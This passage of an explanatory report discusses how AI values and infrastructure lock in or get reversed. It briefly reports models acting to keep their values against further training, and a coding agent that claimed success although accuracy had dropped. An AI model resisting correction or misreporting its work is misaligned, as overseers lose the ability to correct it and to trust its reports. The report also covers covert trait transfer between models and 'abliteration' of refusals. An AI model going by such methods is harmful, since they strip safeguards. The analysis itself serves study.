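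These findings are compatible with those of Bladon and Bent, who accept that their test may have missed leanings a model already had before post-training. The findings also complicate the American policy, because a government that controls enough of the text in its language can influence foreign models without exporting any of its own.

### When one model trains another

Values can also pass from model to model. In ordinary distillation, a company trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. If those answers follow Beijing's line on Taiwan, the student learns that line from them, whoever built the student. An engineer who reads the training data can find those answers and delete them.

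In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the method in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, discard any answer that contains anything else, and train a student model on the rest. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

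When a teacher model and a student model started from the same base model, training the student on numbers the teacher produced passed on the teacher's preference for owls. Two copies of a base model have identical internal settings, so the small changes that make one copy favour owls also slightly alter the numbers it produces. Training the second copy on those numbers pushes its settings in a similar direction. The same numbers have a different effect on a model with different settings.

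Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, failed in both directions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy, then trained students on its answers to general instructions. A student built on the same model improved by about 17 percentage points, and in a later version by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, no better than before.

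The training method also affects how strongly a preference spreads. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When all of a student's settings were free to change, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. With the most restricted form of LoRA, a cheaper method that limits how the settings can change, it did so 87 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that the effect depended on LoRA itself. Feng and colleagues found that other ways of restricting the changes also strengthened the effect, and that training without LoRA needed far more data to produce it.

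A related effect, phantom transfer, crosses between model families more easily. Researchers might tell a teacher model to favour the United Kingdom, have it answer ordinary questions, and delete every answer that seems to refer to the country. Students from other families can still pick up the preference from the remaining answers. But Feng and colleagues report that these answers contain subtle traces that people and AI judges can often identify, so phantom transfer may be closer to ordinary distillation.

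A whole political outlook may not pass from one model to another this way. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that student models sometimes develop a trait that resembles the teacher's without matching it. Most experiments also can't distinguish a student that prefers owls from one that only mentions them more often, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

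The practical risk depends on which model a developer starts with and which model wrote the training text. If a start-up adapts an open-weight model using text from another model built on the same base, the adapted model could pick up traits that the start-up can't find in the text. For a company that trains its own base model on a rival's answers, the main risk is picking up opinions that are visible in those answers.

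### Feedback between models and people

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether a false belief could persist because AI models learn from people who also learn from the models. For example, many users might each tell an AI what they believe about some quantity, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports back. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user said. The user becomes more confident, the AI learns from that confidence, and both count the same evidence again.

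Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, and N − 1 the number of users. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and reaches it otherwise. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause failure. When they simulated the equations with the left-hand side at 1.1, every run settled on a wrong answer. At 0.9 the runs moved towards the right one.

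The result depends heavily on the AI treating its users as independent sources of evidence. If it averaged 100 users, each would have a weight of 0.01, and the left-hand side would equal λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI's belief more than their own. The equations also leave out any conversation between users.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an expert who summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds. But one small model played every part, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies. The simulated people also never received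 new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real-world conversations with OpenAI's models over about a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one.

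Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest users individually. New versions coincided with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People's chatbot messages are also an imperfect measure of their beliefs, since someone may use a chatbot mainly for work.

There is better evidence that the models' own answers are alike. The 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind* compared dozens of models' responses to open-ended requests. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Together with the moral surveys, this suggests that someone who switches to another company's model may not get a very different opinion. These findings don't show that users have adopted the models' opinions.

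### Removing political refusals

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 and named the new model R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company collected about 40,000 prompts on them to build its training data. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions the original had avoided and was just as good at mathematics.

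The change did not fully hold. Researchers at Northeastern University later examined a smaller version of R1 1776 that answered freely in its normal form, but some refusals returned in a compressed copy of the kind people use to save memory. Similarly, a team at Peking University reported in 2024 that further training tends to push models, especially larger ones, back towards their pretraining behaviour.

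Refusals are probably among the easiest political behaviours to remove from a model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that open-weight models are vulnerable to "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and suppresses it. But a model that no longer refuses may still give inaccurate answers. If its training data about Taiwan came largely from state media, for example, it may repeat their claims.

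A model's values also change only if somebody changes them, and most people will use the version a company gives them, much as most people once kept their browser's default cookie setting. A model's political defaults could therefore last for years even if retraining it is cheap.

### Revising the rules

The owner of a closed model, which users can't retrain, can revise the model's values for everyone at once, as Anthropic can with Claude's constitution. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. After publishing a new document, the company still has to train its models to follow it.

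Governments can also change which values they promote. In its July 2025 plan, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI risk guidance the agency had published two and a half years earlier. A country that adopted American AI guidance in 2023 because of the values in it would have found the US government promoting different ones by 2025.

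Future models may be harder to change. In some experiments, trained models have acted to keep their earlier values when given information that further training would change those values. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes research rather than reporting a finding, predicts that models will become harder to steer as their abilities grow. It suggests measuring how much ability a model loses when engineers force it to reverse an established refusal. Even if the prediction is correct, a company could abandon a model that resists change and train another, unless AI systems had gained enough power to prevent it.

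## Which parts of an AI ecosystem could lock in, and where that could be undone

A company that replaces its AI model usually keeps most of what surrounds it. An AI product needs chips and the software that runs on them, a trained model, rules for how the model behaves, and interfaces that connect it to other programs. It may also have to meet legal and safety standards. These layers have different owners, and some are harder to switch away from than others, so one can stay fixed for years while another changes every few months.

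### Chips and CUDA

Most companies that train AI models write their software for Nvidia's chips, using a software layer called CUDA that Nvidia has developed for two decades. CUDA includes ready-made code and tools for debugging and for training one model on thousands of chips. Companies have written millions of lines of their own code on top of it. Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to adoption of Amazon's own chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*.

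Dependence on American chips gives the US government a say in who may train a model, although CUDA doesn't affect what the model says about Taiwan or divorce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before they send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Singapore and three other countries, with exceptions for American companies. It formally repealed the previous administration's chip export rule, which nobody had ever enforced. The US government can therefore change the conditions of access much faster than most customers can switch to other chips.

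Coding agents are making it cheaper to leave Nvidia. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had an agent move ten research projects from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs. Eight projects passed the researchers' test, which required the main result to still hold or match the original code's. The agent's work cost between $2 and $23 per project. But people had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, and 53 of 70 attempts to run the code failed, nearly half of them without an error message. In one case the agent reported success although accuracy had dropped from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent. The researchers chose the ten from projects that looked relatively easy to move, so a large commercial system would probably cost far more to move and check.

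Agents do much worse at writing code for less familiar chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing kernels, small programs that perform one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a chip. One specialised agent got 87 per cent of 110 operations right on an Nvidia chip but 25 per cent on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. So agents may help customers move to Google's chips sooner than they help a new chipmaker find its first customers.

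People in the industry disagree about how much of CUDA's advantage is left. An executive at Rebellions, a Korean rival, told The Next Web that CUDA "is no longer a factor" when companies run finished models instead of training them. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software start-up to Nvidia, thinks checking the agents' code will become the next barrier. The silent failures reported by Sun and colleagues support Xu's view.

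A rival chipmaker can also pay customers to be the first to switch, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. In October 2025 AMD agreed to give OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installed AMD's chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) describe this as a rebate of up to 105 per cent in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*. They previously thought AMD had no chance of catching Nvidia, but have changed their minds.

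Leaving CUDA would not necessarily spread control more widely. The research group Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A customer who moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's may therefore be no more independent. The customer may also depend on the owner of the coding agent that did the work. Schieferdecker argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) that as AI writes more of the world's software, control over the means of producing it becomes a new source of path dependence.

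### How often people change models

Customers who dislike a model's political or moral leanings can switch to another model, or retrain it if its weights are open. Figures on how easily customers switch differ widely.

Closed models have about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, according to MIT and Georgia Tech research cited in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). The research used data from OpenRouter, which lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's own 2025 study put closed models at 70 per cent. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 per cent over the year, after rising from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 per cent. In a later snapshot, described in the investor Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*,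 open-weight models had 69.1 per cent and closed models 30.9 per cent.

That reversal happened in a small and unusual market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens, the chunks of text that models process, and says it attracts people who prefer open models. OpenRouter's users can change models by editing a line of code. According to Tunguz, the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi within about a year, and several newer models then took share from them.

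Businesses that buy directly from a supplier seem to switch less often. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 11 per cent of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. These teams were more loyal to a supplier than to a particular model, so the supplier could change the values in its product without losing their business.

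Suppliers can also force a change on customers who would rather keep their existing setup. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications that depended on it faced costly migrations, according to Brookings.

### Behaviour rules and the retirement of GPT-4o

Behaviour rules, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, determine how a model weighs a user's wishes against other people's interests and the company's own limits. They are the easiest layer to change, because one company writes them and users have nothing to install. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and withdrew it within days.

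Users had less success when they tried to keep a model. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to the older model's warmth, and some described losing it as a bereavement. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

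Users' resistance kept GPT-4o available for another six months. If it had been an open-weight model, they could have kept running it or paid someone else to. For users of closed models, losing values they like may be a bigger risk than being stuck with values they can't escape, because the company can withdraw the model.

### How the Model Context Protocol gained authorisation

An AI agent needs a way to open files, search databases and operate other programs. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers could connect a tool once and use it with any model that supports the protocol. The assistant is the client and the tool is the server. A protocol like this affects whose permission an agent needs and how much it can do with that permission.

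The first version of the protocol had no authorisation scheme, so servers had no standard way to check what an agent was allowed to do. Chan calls this one of the protocol's biggest missing pieces in *How MCP Leverages OAuth 2.1 and RFC 9728 for Authorization*. It mattered little at first because servers typically ran on the user's own computer and could use the passwords and keys already stored there. *MCP Authentication* explains that this stopped working when companies put their servers in the cloud, where anyone could try to connect.

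A new version in March 2025, less than five months after the first, added a scheme based on OAuth. This is an established method for letting one program use your account on another without giving it your password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant as it fetches a presentation from a company's file store under the current rules:

1. The assistant asks for the file without any credentials. The file store refuses, and points to a document listing the authorisation servers it trusts.
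2. The assistant sends the user to one of those servers to log in and approve the request. It names the file store as the only place where it will use the permission. It also makes up a random secret and sends a scrambled version of it.
3. The authorisation server sends back a temporary code. If the reply names the server that sent it, the assistant must check that this is the one it expected.
4. The assistant exchanges the code and the original secret for a token, a digital pass that expires quickly. A thief who intercepted the code would not have the secret.
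5. The assistant shows the token with every request. The file store checks that the token is meant for it and covers the request. If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the store refuses and names the extra permission it would need.

Engineers tightened the scheme in stages, making the scrambled secret compulsory in November 2025 and the check on the sender compulsory in July 2026, but some gaps remain. Model Context Protocol's draft *Authorization* made the whole scheme optional, so a server that checked nothing could still comply. Dissanayaka also points out that the user consents once, while the agent may act on that consent hundreds of requests later in ways the user never imagined.

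Control of the protocol changed too. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business backed it. By then developers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month, AlgeriaTech News reports. The protocol's maintainers still make the day-to-day technical decisions, but they no longer all work for Anthropic. One of them, a Microsoft engineer, describes the July 2026 revision in McCaffrey (2026), *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*.

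That revision was the largest since the protocol's launch. It removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so every request must now be self-contained (Nwodo and Garg 2026, *Governance as Infrastructure*). The maintainers also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This protects companies that have built on the protocol, but it could keep a harmful feature in place for another year.

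Engineers took almost 23 years to publish a standard that hid the server name in TLS. MCP added its missing authorisation much faster, partly because nobody profited from the gap. Companies needed authorisation to sell access to remote servers, and there were few old installations to upgrade. We can infer little from this about how quickly the foundation would remove a feature that its members made money from. The foundation's founders and main backers are all companies, which may want different things from the people whose files the agents open.

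MCP's rivals mostly do a different job. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents to talk to each other, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's competing protocol merged into Agent2Agent that summer. A developer can support both MCP and Agent2Agent at once.

### Safety standards and the law

The European Union's AI Act states in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas (2024) point out in *Governing Through Standards* that these standards are voluntary, but a company that ignores them must show in detail that its own method gives the same protection.

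The Commission wants the standards to respect EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. These values are abstract, but a standard needs requirements that a laboratory can test. Suppose a committee requires a hiring system to be right for 95 per cent of applicants overall. If nine-tenths of applicants belong to a majority group, a system that is right for 97 per cent of them and 77 per cent of the minority would pass. It would fail if the committee required 95 per cent for each group. Few people outside the committee would notice this choice, but it could affect applicants for as long as the standard lasted.

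International bodies have mostly avoided choosing a set of values. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas describe a technical report on AI ethics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that does not advocate any specific set. The two researchers propose a minimum set of values that everybody accepts, with each region free to configure the rest. Their proposal is close to the tussle principle and has the same difficulty with governments that reject the minimum.

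European standards bodies write the harmonised standards, but the Commission can reject them and issue its own specifications. In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance is even easier to change, as the government showed when it ordered a revision in 2025.

Europe's AI standards may become harder to change once companies have built their testing and paperwork around them and auditors have trained on them, but this process has barely begun. In 2024, Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas reported high hopes that the standards would be ready by 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

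### Export packages for whole stacks

The American government is trying to sell several layers together. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to offer packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Under Secretary William Kimmitt said the aim was to build the world's AI on "American technology, standards, and values".

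The department received 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it approved the first 33. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that sellers will get faster export reviews and help with finance. Separately, the department announced a deal with Qatar to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

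Bundling can keep a customer who would otherwise leave. Suppose a stack has five layers, each costing 2 to replace, and a rival offers a model worth 3 more than the current one. A buyer who can replace the model alone gains 1 by switching. A buyer whose layers work only as a set would have to pay 10 to gain 3, and so keeps the old model and whatever values it carries.

The packages may not be tightly tied. Salesforce's package runs other companies' models as well as its own, and since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for single deals without offering a whole stack. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that industry would have made anyway. An approved package is only an offer, so the 33 approvals don't measure what foreign governments have bought.

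### The conditions for reversal, layer by layer

DNSSEC partly lacked the conditions that helped people reform the encrypted web, WHOIS and UTF-8. Those conditions hold more fully in some layers of an AI ecosystem than in others.

| | Chips and CUDA | Trained models | Behaviour rules | Agent protocols | Legal and safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few decisive actors | Yes: Nvidia, large cloud companies, the US government | Yes for closed models, no for open-weight ones | Yes: one company per model | Yes: maintainers and large AI companies | Yes: governments and standards committees |
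| Works alongside the old system | Partly: a company can run both, but must adapt its code | Yes | Only if the company keeps the old version | Yes, though some revisions break older software | Partly: a company can prove compliance another way |
| First movers benefit | Sometimes, through lower costs or payments from a rival | Often, through price or quality | Uncertain: a company may please or lose users | Yes for security that customers demand | Little, unless the law rewards it |
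| Outside law | Strong: export controls | Strong in China, weaker elsewhere | Strong in China, weaker elsewhere | Little so far | Decisive in the EU |
| Triggering event | Coding agents, from about 2025 | A major release every few months | User protests of 2025 | Servers moving to the cloud | None yet |

Chips look like the hardest layer to switch away from, though switching is getting easier. Behaviour rules have few technical barriers to change, but whether they change depends on the company that owns them. Legal standards are not yet settled and could become the slowest to change, because a company gains little by moving ahead of the law.

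### Proposed remedies

Brookings recommends that governments require data portability, interoperability and nondiscriminatory access to the data, computing power and models that AI companies need. The EU has started with cloud services, where from 12 January 2027 its Data Act bans most charges for switching providers. This lowers the cost of moving files and programs to another company's chips.

Portability will probably help less with models than with phone numbers. A phone number works the same way on any network, but instructions that a company has refined for one model may work badly with another, so the company still has to test and rewrite them. Sun and colleagues recommend that teams moving to new chips keep independent reference runs to check the results against, and this would also help teams that change models.

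**Open weights** let people keep using a model after its maker drops it, or retrain a model to remove political censorship. They do little for anyone who lacks the chips to run the model or who keeps using the version a company hosts.

**Procurement rules** let a government use its buying power against lock-in. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI supplier, for instance by requiring portable data and models. Agencies could satisfy the American OSI mandate of 1990 with software they never used, and a portability clause could be equally ineffective if no agency ever tries it out.

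**Review dates** force somebody to reconsider a choice. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and to evaluate the whole law every four years from 2029. But a review doesn't make switching easier, and Japan's industrial standards have often lasted for decades despite regular reviews.

**Amendment procedures** could make behaviour rules less dependent on one company's wishes. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle bring one back. In both cases the company still decides what to change or restore. A notice period like MCP's would at least give users time to object or leave, although a company would need an exception for urgent safety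 fixes.

### Reversal for the worse

The tools that can undo a bad choice can often undo a good one. Retraining that removes a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square can also remove its refusal to help build a weapon. A government can use procurement to avoid depending on one supplier, or to promote its own politics. In July 2025 a presidential order required American agencies to buy only language models that met its definition of ideological neutrality, and a later president could write a different definition. People who think today's rules are good might therefore prefer them to be hard to change.

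Suppose good rules have a 2 per cent chance of turning bad each year, and bad rules have a 6 per cent chance of turning good. In the long run, the rules will be good 75 per cent of the time. A reform that doubles both chances leaves that share unchanged but halves the average length of bad periods, from about 17 years to 8, and of good periods, from 50 years to 25. The reform helps people who start with bad rules and hurts people who start with good ones.

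One reply is that we don't know which position we are in. The companies training today's models may have blind spots like the one that left the server name readable in 2003. People who are unsure about their own rules have more reason to want any bad period to be short.

A company could also make some changes harder than others, for example by letting staff tighten a safety rule overnight but requiring notice and outside review before they loosen one. This would make good changes more likely relative to bad ones if people agreed on which changes count as tightening, but they often won't. Some users would see a new refusal to discuss an election as protection, while others would call it censorship.

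A third reply is to protect people's ability to reverse rules more strongly than any particular rule. A bad rule about how an AI behaves does limited damage if a later vote or a rival product can undo it. A change that abolishes the vote or shuts out the rival is much more dangerous, so it should be the hardest to make. Open weights are a difficult case for this view because they preserve other people's power to change a model, but a company that has published them can never take them back.
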